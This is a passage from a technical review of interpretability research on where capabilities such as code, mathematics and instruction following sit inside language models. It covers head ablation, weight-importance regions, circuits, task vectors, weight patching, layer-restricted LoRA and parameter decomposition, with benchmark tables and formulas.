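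WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that bear on weapons or attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the best five heads lowered the biology score from 72.5 to 72.0, chemistry from 53.2 to 50.0 and cybersecurity from 45.9 to 43.3. No search procedure lowered the scores much more. In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, removing one head in the first layer lowered the biology score from 64.5 to 23.4, which is no better than guessing.

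Removing the head reduced the model's score on WMDP, whose questions include dangerous biology, but it also reduced the score on MMLU, which covers law, history and many other subjects, from 60.4 to 23.7. The GSM8K score barely changed. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head handles a format, multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and that the knowledge itself is elsewhere. A researcher who had run only WMDP might have concluded that the head was responsible for dangerous biology.

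### From heads to single weights

A head in Llama 3.1 8B has about a million weights of its own, and a capability might depend on a small fraction of them or on weights outside the heads. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore select individual weights from the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

Nobody can test seven billion weights one at a time, so the search begins with gradients. Setting a weight $\theta$ to zero changes it by $-\theta$, and by the approximation given in the first section this changes the loss by about $-\theta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$. Kum and colleagues use the size of this quantity as the importance of a weight for a body of text $\mathcal{D}$, which they divide into domains $d$:

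$$I_{\mathcal{D}} = \sum_{d} |\theta\, g_d|$$

Here $g_d$ is the derivative $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$, added up over all the texts in domain $d$. Kum and colleagues compute this score twice, once on code in ten programming languages ($\mathcal{C}$) and once on Wikipedia articles in six human languages ($\mathcal{W}$). Then they take the weights with the highest scores for code and subtract any that are also among the highest for general text:

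$$R = \mathrm{top}_k(I_{\mathcal{C}}) \setminus \mathrm{top}_k(I_{\mathcal{W}})$$

The result $R$ is a capability region. The idea of subtracting comes from *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ et al., 2025), which isolated weights for mathematical reasoning without computing gradients. With $k$ at 0.5 per cent, the region for code in Llama 3.1 8B has 23.7 million weights, about a third of one per cent of the weights in the layers. The subtraction removes the rest of the 0.5 per cent.

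To show that it matters which weights are removed, not just how many, Kum and colleagues also remove a control set. This set has the same number of weights from each matrix and the same distribution of weight sizes as the region, but shares no weights with it. The table gives the results at 0.5 per cent. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

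| Model | Weights removed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Code region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| Mistral 7B | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
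| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Code region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

After the region is removed, none of the three models can solve any programming tasks, while the control reduces that ability only slightly. The HumanEval tasks are in Python, which Kum and colleagues had left out of the code they used to find the region, so the region matters for programming beyond the languages used in the search.

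Removing the region also harms mathematics and general language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the GSM8K score falls from 81.5 to 18.0, compared with 74.5 for the control, and perplexity nearly doubles, while the control barely raises it. Kum and colleagues describe the region as biased towards code but not exclusive to it. Their procedure makes this likely because they subtract weights that matter for Wikipedia but not weights that matter for mathematics, so weights that serve both code and mathematics can remain in the region.

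The results differ in the other two models. In Mistral 7B, most of the loss on GSM8K also occurs with the control, and removing the region lowers the score by only 7 points more. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference is 8 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of this size may be chance. The same method therefore produced a region shared with mathematics in one model and a fairly specific region in the other two, and there is no way to predict which it will produce.

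Both Bair and colleagues and Kum and colleagues cite studies suggesting that safety behaviour, too, may depend on a small part of a model.

### Whether a region survives changes to the model

Developers often alter a model before they deploy it, and a map of its weights would be of limited use if every alteration made it obsolete. Kum and colleagues tested three kinds of change:

- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, in this case four.
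- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, in this case 30 per cent.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, whose product one can then add to them.

Kum and colleagues applied seven methods (three of quantisation, three of pruning, and LoRA) to three models, giving 21 cases. In each case, they removed from the altered model the region they had found in the reference model. For LoRA, the reference was a copy of the same model that had undergone full fine-tuning on the same data. HumanEval scores fell to zero or close to it every time, while models that lost control weights kept at least 61 per cent of their score, so by this test the region persists in the altered models.

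Repeating the search on the altered models typically recovered about 60 per cent of the original region, and as little as 22 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B after one method of pruning. Chance in the choice of texts cannot explain this, because repeating the search on an unaltered model with different texts recovered at least 92.7 per cent on average.

Kum and colleagues then removed three sets of weights separately: those in both regions, those only in the old one and those only in the new one. Removing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 cases, including six where they were the smallest set. In Llama 3.2 3B after one method of quantisation, for example, removing the 4.2 million shared weights lowered the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6, while removing the 6.1 million found only in the old region lowered it only to 18.9.

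Programming therefore seems to require a core set of weights, while the other weights identified depend on the details of the search. The core alone does not account for everything, since removing it reduced the HumanEval score to exactly zero in only four cases. The changes were also mild. The fine-tuning, for instance, used 500 general-purpose examples, and long retraining on new programming tasks might reorganise the model more thoroughly.

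### Neurons, and the trouble with outliers

A neuron is smaller than an attention head but larger than a single weight. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons can be assigned to capabilities but not to individual facts. They first tested methods meant to find where a model stores a fact, using GPT-J, an older open-weight model. They took 1,000 facts, had each rephrased four times, and applied the methods to every version. A method that finds where a fact is stored should point to nearly the same place however the fact is worded. In the best case, the places found for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37.3 per cent.

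One method, which assigns a fact to a few neurons, did worse in this test than choosing neurons at random. Setting those few neurons to zero made the right answer less likely in 72.4 per cent of cases, compared with 82.6 per cent for the same number of random neurons.

Huang and colleagues then looked for neurons shared by many prompts of the same kind, which they called commonality neurons. They report that the neurons found on GSM8K overlap by 96.42 per cent, and that experiments across datasets show these neurons are responsible for capabilities. The high overlap shows that the search is stable, unlike the fact-finding methods. But it is poor evidence that the neurons are specific to mathematics, because neurons that are very active on every text would also turn up in every search.

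In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the models' language, and AlKhamissi and colleagues interpreted them as a language network like the one in the human brain. Hanna and colleagues object that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Any search for large differences is likely to select these outliers, and merely storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. The experiment might therefore have found outliers rather than a language network.

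The objection applies unevenly to the other work in this section. Bair and colleagues choose heads by the accuracy lost, not by the size of their activations, and obtained a similar loss when they replaced outputs with averages, so outliers are an unlikely explanation for the mathematics heads. The case of Kum and colleagues is harder to judge. For a matrix that computes $y = Wx$, the gradient of one weight is

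$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

which grows with the activation $x_j$ that the weight receives. Weights that read from an outlier thus tend to get high importance scores. The control set matches the region in the size of the weights but not in the size of the activations they receive, so it cannot rule this out. Subtracting the weights important for Wikipedia should remove many outliers, since these matter for all text. The rise in perplexity suggests that some general machinery remained in the region all the same.

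### Circuits instead of lesions

Hanna and colleagues avoid zeros altogether by looking for circuits, as the previous section described. Where Bair and colleagues ask which few heads a task cannot lose, a search for circuits asks how much of the model a task needs to keep. Hanna and colleagues rank the connections between heads and feed-forward blocks by their estimated effect. They keep the strongest connections and feed the rest with activations from a prompt that calls for a different answer. The measure of success is

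$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the performance of the whole model, $m_C$ that of the circuit and $m_\emptyset$ that of the model when every activation comes from the other prompt. They accept the smallest circuit with $F$ of at least 0.85.

How much of a model a circuit takes up depends on whether one counts connections or whole heads and blocks. In five models with two to eight billion weights, the circuit for making verbs agree with subjects uses on average 0.71 per cent of the connections, and the one for recalling the colours of objects in a list uses 3 per cent. When Hanna and colleagues select whole heads and blocks instead, an average circuit takes up about a quarter of the model.

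As mentioned in the previous section, circuits for different tasks overlap little. Two such circuits share a median of 11 to 15 per cent of all the connections that appear in either one. In Llama 3 8B, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for simple sums shared little even with the circuit for naming a year later than a given one. Circuits typically recovered only 11 to 14 per cent of the model's performance on tasks of their own kind, and 5 per cent or less on tasks of the other kind.

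The feed-forward blocks were the only components that all circuits shared, and every circuit included all of them. This helps explain why the heads that Bair and colleagues found are not sufficient. Their search covers only heads, not the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights.

### Heads whose removal helps

All of these searches are for parts whose removal harms performance. In Bair and colleagues' regression, removing a head can also raise accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads like this in three models with about three billion weights each. They removed each head on its own and kept the ten whose removal helped most (or hurt least). They then tried all 175 combinations of up to three of those ten and chose the best. To guard against lucky choices, they measured the final gain on questions not used in the search.

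Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and test. SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face, had the largest gain, rising from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent on Arithmetic. That test has 1,000 questions, so a gain of this size is unlikely to be luck. Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.3 points on the same test and 5.2 on MBPP. Other gains were much smaller. SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain on MBPP was only eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be luck.

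It seems odd that training should leave a model with heads it would be better off without. Nguyen and colleagues show with a toy model how this can happen even when training succeeds completely. (They worked out the theorems with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and checked the results themselves.) The model has three heads and predicts a number from three features of its input, as $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where each coefficient is the sum of what the three heads contribute. It has to learn two tasks. In task A the right answer ignores the first feature and multiplies the second by $b$. In task B the right answer multiplies the first feature by $a$ and the third by $c$. The average squared errors are

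$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

The best value of $w_0$ is 0 for task A and $a$ for task B. Training on both equally gives $w_0 = a/2$, with an error of $a^2/4$ on each task. No other setting gives a lower total error.

This solution does not determine which head supplies which coefficient. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that if all weights start out very small and random, ordinary training puts almost the whole of each coefficient into one head, and each of the three heads is equally likely to get it. The disputed first feature is therefore alone in its head with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. In that case, removing the head sets $w_0$ to zero and leaves the other coefficients almost unchanged. The error on task A disappears, and the error on task B rises from $a^2/4$ to $a^2$.

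If something similar happens in real models, a head whose removal improves arithmetic serves another task, and removing it should worsen performance on that task. Nguyen and colleagues published gains only for the task they used to choose the heads, so this prediction is still open. They do not claim that their theory explains the gains in SmolLM3. The toy model is given its features and only has to divide them among its heads, whereas a language model also has to learn its features.

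## Finding a capability by comparing a model before and after training

The searches described so far take one finished model and remove parts of it. A researcher who also has the version from before some stage of training can subtract the old weights from the new ones and look for the capability in what changed:

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{tuned} - \theta_{base}$$

The two versions share an architecture and differ only in their weights, so any difference in how they respond to the same prompt, apart from randomness in word choice, must come from $\Delta\theta$. Ilharco and colleagues (2023) called this list of changes a task vector. They added the task vectors of several fine-tuned models to the original weights to combine what the models had learned. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) looked for a small part of the change that would be enough to produce the new capability. They copied a limited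 set of fine-tuned weights into the original model, which they called grafting.

Comparing a model before and after training can locate only what that training added. It also requires both checkpoints, so it can't be done for a model whose developer publishes only the final one.

### How many weights training changes

Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones would almost be enough to locate what training added if only a few weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changes far too many. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that supervised fine-tuning altered 85 to 94 per cent of the weights in the models they examined.

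Reinforcement learning looked more promising. The model typically writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had stayed the same in ten released models trained with reinforcement learning or related methods. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were almost identical to the old ones and did slightly better on tests. One scored 72.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, up from 69.8.

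The number of weights that count as changed depends on the threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed threshold is unreliable because models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers is wider for larger numbers. Using a threshold that grows with the size of the weight, they found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

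The same format, bfloat16, explains much of why so few weights seem to change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) points out that rounding to bfloat16 erases any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical step in reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003, so it needs about 26 steps in the same direction. The training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which these small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies during the training of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. In each step, over 99 per cent of the 32-bit weights changed, but only about 0.6 per cent of the bfloat16 weights did.

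Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had estimated that about 70 per cent of the weights in one run stayed untouched throughout. Training therefore pushes nearly every weight to change, but only some of the changes survive rounding in the stored model. Those changes are still real, since the released model runs on the rounded weights. But whether a weight changes depends partly on its size, because a small weight needs a smaller update to reach the next rounded value.

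Which weights change also depends on the starting model. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model with 1.5 billion weights. Some trained on mathematics, some on code and some on a mixture. In one middle layer, of the weights that at least one of two runs had changed, both runs had changed 55 to 60 per cent on average, depending on the matrix. Chance would give 37 to 47 per cent. When they rewrote the starting model's matrices without changing its output, the extra overlap disappeared. This suggests that the overlap came from the layout of the weights rather than the subject being taught.

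If training on mathematics and training on code tend to change the same weights, a list of changed weights is a poor guide to which weights are responsible for either capability. The retraining experiment doesn't solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues also restricted reinforcement learning to small weights that they picked by looking only at the starting model, which doesn't require knowing what the training will teach. Training still went almost as it does when every weight can change.

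*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that separate reinforcement learning runs do not converge on shared directions. This could still be consistent with the evidence above, because two runs can change the same weights in different directions. The paper also found that the share of changed weights grows during training, which is another reason not to treat any one percentage as a property of the capability.

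### Copying weights from one model into the other

We have to test the changes to find out which ones matter. Sun and colleagues do this one head or neuron at a time with Weight Patching, the method they use to tell a source from a relay. They applied it to instruction following in three Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights, each paired with its fine-tuned version.

1. Choose an instruction that a program can check, such as to write the whole answer in capital letters, and collect prompts with and without it.
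2. Run the fine-tuned model on both kinds of prompt and average the difference in the residual stream at one position. The result is a vector $v$, the direction in which the instruction pushes the model's internal state.
3. Compute such a vector for each candidate layer, add it to the base model's stream at that layer, and keep the layer where this does most to make the base model obey.
4. Define $F$ as the similarity between a model's state at that layer and $v$. The fine-tuned model has a higher $F$ than the base model, and the difference is the gap to explain.
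5. Copy the weights of one head or neuron $c$ from the fine-tuned model into the base model, run the same prompt, and measure how much of the gap closes.

This fraction, averaged over prompts, is the score $E(c)$ defined earlier. The exact score requires a new run for every part, so Sun and colleagues also estimate it from the gradient at the base model:

$$E(c) \approx \frac{\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

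Here $p$ runs over the weights of part $c$. For the neurons of the 8B model, the exact test took five and a half days on three graphics cards, and the approximation took five seconds. Their top 20 heads overlapped by about two thirds in every model. Their top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80 per cent in the 3B model, but only 53 per cent in the 8B model and 49 per cent in the 13B model. The approximation is therefore good enough for a shortlist, and Sun and colleagues check the highest-ranked candidates with the exact test.

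They then compared Weight Patching with a form of activation patching that copies a part's activation, instead of its weights, from the fine-tuned model. On the capital-letters task in the 3B model, copying activations mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Switching off a few of those heads made the model much worse at following the instruction, but putting only their fine-tuned weights into the base model restored little of this ability. Switching off the early neurons did more damage, and copying their fine-tuned weights into the base model restored much more of the ability.

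These results are the basis for the three stages described earlier, from early sources through relays in the middle layers to later parts that produce the text. This account also fits the finding that the important heads attend much more to the words of the instruction than the same heads in the base model do. It fits the finding that neurons' incoming weights matter more than their outgoing ones, too, which we would expect if fine-tuning mainly changed what the neurons respond to.

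The overlap between the neurons found by Weight Patching and those found by tracing is weaker supporting evidence than it looks. Sun and colleagues traced which earlier neurons feed the 20 most important heads, and Weight Patching had also found about 35 per cent of these neurons on average. This is far above chance, as two random lists of 2,000 neurons from the 8B model would share less than half a per cent. But the tracing multiplies the same weight changes by gradients that derive from the same $F$, so some agreement follows from the arithmetic. The tests in which Sun and colleagues removed and restored parts of the model are better evidence.

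The choice of tasks also limits the claim. Sun and colleagues took their instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can verify, and kept the six for which step 2 gave a usable vector. The three stages may not describe instructions without such a clear internal direction. The important neurons differed even among these six, since copying 2,000 early neurons found for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction. Instruction following may therefore be several capabilities with a similar layout.

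In step 3, adding $v$ to the base model's activations made it follow instructions better without changing its weights, so the base model must already have been able to write in capitals or add a title. Fine-tuning seems to have trained it to use these skills when asked, so Weight Patching probably found the weights that connect a request to a skill, not the weights that produce the skill itself.

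Sun and colleagues tested their scores in practice by using them to merge three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, specialised in code, mathematics and instructions. At each head and neuron, the versions with higher scores contributed more to the merged weights. This gave the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations, but the whole lead came from IFEval. For code and instructions together, the merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, against 33.3 for the best rival method, and averaged 34.5 on the other five benchmarks, against 34.8. The instruction model scored only 35.5 on IFEval, so merging did more than transfer that model's ability.

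### Moving channels to restore a lost ability

Fine-tuning can also destroy abilities, and comparing models might show what to restore. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, used two models that Alibaba developed from Qwen2.5 7B. The general model answers in many languages. The mathematics model is better at mathematics in English and Chinese, but much worse at science questions in other languages. Jin and colleagues tried to restore the ability to answer those science questions without losing the improvement in mathematics.

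Jin and colleagues compared the mathematics model with the general model channel by channel. A channel is one row of a weight matrix together with the single number it outputs. They gave both models the same texts, recorded how much each channel's output differed on average, and selected the 1 per cent of channels with the largest differences, about 17,500. They did this separately for science in each of nine languages. The selected rows together contained 4.73 per cent of the weights. They moved each of these weights 40 per cent of the way from the mathematics model's value to the general model's.

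| Model | Mathematics, English and Chinese | Science, nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| With selected channels moved | 87.4 | 16.0 |
| With the whole task vector added | 87.6 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuned only | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Channels moved, then fine-tuned | 85.0 | 19.2 |

Moving the channels recovered more science performance than adding the whole task vector did, and lowered mathematics performance only slightly. Two other merging methods scored 13.0 and 13.2 on science. Moving the channels and then fine-tuning briefly scored 2.5 points higher on science and 3.8 points higher on mathematics than fine-tuning alone.

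The transfer probably did not move scientific ability, though. The science questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing yields about 25 per cent, and even the general model scores no better. A model can score as low as 12 per cent only if it often fails to give a valid answer or has a strong bias against the right one. The transfer may only have made the mathematics model answer in the expected form more often when the question is in Swahili or Thai.

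The overlaps between channels also suggest that the search separates languages much better than subjects. Jin and colleagues describe the channels for different abilities as naturally disentangled, because those for English mathematics and Arabic mathematics overlap by only 25 per cent. But English mathematics and English science share 68 per cent of their channels, and Arabic mathematics and Arabic science share 81 per cent.

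It also selects channels by their activations, so it can pick out channels that only pass on changes made elsewhere. A channel's output may differ between the two models because its input differs, even if its own weights are the same. Jin and colleagues found that the selected channels overlapped by only 4 to 6 per cent with the 1 per cent whose weights differed most, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. They take this to mean that the important channels were not fully trained, but the overlap could also be low because many of them only pass on such changes.

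In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues combined three specialised versions of Llama 2 13B. Moving channels gave an average score of 41.8 across mathematics, science and code, compared with 41.6 for adding whole task vectors. They suggest that selection matters less here because these models differed less from one another. If so, the method mainly limits the damage when two models differ a great deal.

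### Training only some layers

Both studies compare models that developers had already trained, so nobody can be sure which skills the models had beforehand. One way to avoid this problem is to teach a model things it cannot have known and control which weights training can change. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*. They froze the original weights and trained LoRA matrices in either a quarter of the layers (early, middle or late) or all of them.

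Ramnauth and Scassellati invented 25 items of each of five kinds: new words for familiar concepts, facts, rules about when to respond in a certain way, causal rules, and procedures with steps in a fixed order. The model saw 8 or 10 training examples of each item. They then measured acquisition (accuracy on new wordings of what the model had learned), transfer (accuracy on new uses of it) and boundedness (how often the model avoided applying it where it did not belong). The table compares training in all layers with training in the part of the model that did best overall or offered the best balance.

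| What the model learned | Layers trained | Acquisition | Acquisition, all layers | Transfer | Transfer, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Early | 97.2 | 99.7 | 40.6 | 84.9 |
| Facts | Late | 52.1 | 89.6 | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| Response rules | Middle | 88.0 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| Causal rules | Middle | 98.5 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 |
| Procedures | Middle | 75.6 | 82.7 | 62.4 | 68.7 |

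The early layers could learn a new word almost perfectly, but the model could not use the word well in new ways. These layers learned facts poorly, with an acquisition score of 32.4. For response rules, the late layers learned the response slightly better than the middle layers, but the middle layers were 21.6 points better at withholding it when the rule did not apply.

Training all layers gave the best acquisition and transfer throughout, but it wasn't always the most selective. A model trained on new words in all layers avoided misapplying them 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when only the early layers were trained. High boundedness can also reflect excessive caution. After late-layer training on procedures, the model rejected 8.3 per cent of complete procedures as incomplete.

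Training all layers involves four times as many trainable weights as training a quarter of them, so Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two controls. One used larger LoRA matrices for the quarter, and the other used smaller ones for the full set. The main patterns largely persisted, so the number of trainable weights doesn't explain them.

They also repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. In all four, late layers were better than early ones at transferring facts, middle layers were better than early ones at transferring procedures, and middle layers were better than late ones at withholding response rules. Early layers' advantage at learning words and middle layers' advantage at transferring causal rules each held in three of the four models.

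These results show where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it stores what it learned in pretraining. A model being trained on an invented procedure can already follow steps in order, and a LoRA matrix in the middle layers may work well because it can use existing weights elsewhere in the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati reject the idea that their results reveal separate modules.

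Researchers also can't tell from one model's results exactly where to train another. Across the five models, which model was trained explained 34 per cent of the variation in the results, and the kind of thing it learned explained 25 per cent. Part of the difference between models may come from the amount of training, which Ramnauth and Scassellati tuned for Llama and then used unchanged for the others. Gemma, the exception for causal rules, learned them much better with more examples.

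## Splitting the weights into components that are not neurons or heads

The searches described so far divide a model into heads, neurons and channels. These units come from how the designers arranged the model's multiplications, but training can give one unit several jobs or spread one job over several units. In either case, a search that can only choose among these units will miss the natural boundaries between jobs.

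### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions for, a feature being some property of the input that the model keeps track of, such as whether the text is in French. Suppose a vector of activations has only two entries but must represent three features, A, B and C. The model can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

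$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only B is present, the vector is $b$. A later layer can test for each feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. The dot product is 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C, so after the negative values become zero, the result is exactly right. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the test gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

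Suppose a researcher looks for feature B by switching off one entry at a time. Switching off the first entry removes A and lowers B and C to 0.75. Switching off the second leaves A unchanged but reduces both B and C to the vector (−0.5, 0), so the later layer cannot distinguish them. Neither entry is specific to B, although B has a definite direction. Searching for individual weights runs into the same difficulty, since each weight reads from one entry and writes to another.

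### What autoencoders and transcoders leave out

The usual way to recover such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any one input. There can be many more directions than entries in $h$. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few directions. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the output of several layers.

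These methods have revealed a great deal about what models represent, but they describe activations. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that finding a feature doesn't directly show which weights create, use or transform it. Braun and colleagues add that a transcoder is a new network with a different form and often a greater capacity than the block it replaces, so it may compute the same output in a different way.

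A related problem is feature splitting. When researchers allow a longer list of directions, a broad feature often breaks up into several narrower ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one feature for every text in its training data. It would reproduce the model's behaviour on those texts but reveal nothing about how the model works.

### From whole models to rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, represented the weights as a sum of components, each as large as the full set of weights, so a hundred components took up a hundred times the memory of the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later that year, used much smaller components and tested them by removing random amounts of each. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and other researchers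 applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small.

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It is the first version to cover all the layers of a language model trained on ordinary text. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and multiplies the direction $u_c by it, so it reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so a matrix that acts on the two-entry vector above could have three pieces, reading along $a$, $b$ and $c$.

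Braun and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents and use "component" for a group of them from different matrices. They found that most pieces are interpretable without grouping, so "component" here means a single piece.

### Choosing among the possible sums

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components in infinitely many ways, most of them arbitrary. VPD searches for a decomposition in which the model needs only a few components to process each input.

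To decide which are needed, it trains a second network together with the components. This network takes the model's activations on a text and gives every component a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the component there. An importance of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, each component is multiplied by a factor

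$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the factor is always 1 and the component stays. If $g_c$ is 0, the factor equals $r_c$ and can take any value. The altered matrix is $W'(r) = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$, plus $\Delta$ multiplied by a factor of its own. The model should give nearly the same output for every possible choice of $r$.

This is the strong demand mentioned earlier, which the connections of neuron 0 in the Space Invaders network would not meet. A weaker test that removes all the unimportant components at once would miss components that cancel each other out.

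The strong demand also rules out a decomposition that is merely a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for every text, built to reproduce the right output on that text, and would treat all the other components as unimportant there. It would get a perfect score on the weaker test but fail the strong demand, because switching some of the other components back on would disturb the output.

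Nobody can try every $r$, so VPD approximates the demand with two kinds of choice. The complete loss, with the coefficients that Braun and colleagues used, is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{random} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{worst} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{few} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{rare} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{rest}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{random}$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when every $r_c$ is random. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.
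- $\mathcal{L}_{worst}$ is the same quantity for an $r$ chosen to do as much damage as possible. Gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, searches for it.
- $\mathcal{L}_{few}$ penalises the number of components in use. It adds up $g_c^{\,p}$ over all components and averages the total over token positions. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a simple count.
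- $\mathcal{L}_{rare}$ penalises components that many inputs need.
- $\mathcal{L}_{rest}$ is the average squared entry of $\Delta$. It keeps the remainder small, so that the components account for nearly all of the original weights.

The penalty on frequent use has the formula

$$\mathcal{L}_{rare} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

where $N$ is the number of token positions in the batch and $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over them. Without it, two unrelated computations used on different texts could share one component at no extra cost. If a component has an importance of 1 at eight positions and 0 elsewhere, its term in the sum is $8 \log_2 9$, or about 25. Two components needed at four positions each contribute about 19 together, so the loss favours splitting. This doesn't always succeed. Braun and colleagues saw signs that some components took part in two unrelated computations,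 depending on whether $v_c \cdot x$ was positive or negative, and they are not confident that any of the five terms has the best possible form.

### How much of the model the components reproduce

Braun and colleagues tested VPD on a model they had trained themselves, with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, and left out the table that converts tokens into vectors. Of the 38,912 components available in training, about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 components, or 2.1 per cent of those in use, had an importance above zero at each token position.

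The table shows how well the model predicts text when different components are on. Every row leaves out $\Delta$. The last column converts each loss into a share of the original model's training, so 27 per cent means the altered model predicts as well as the original did 27 per cent of the way through training.

| Components switched on | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
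| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

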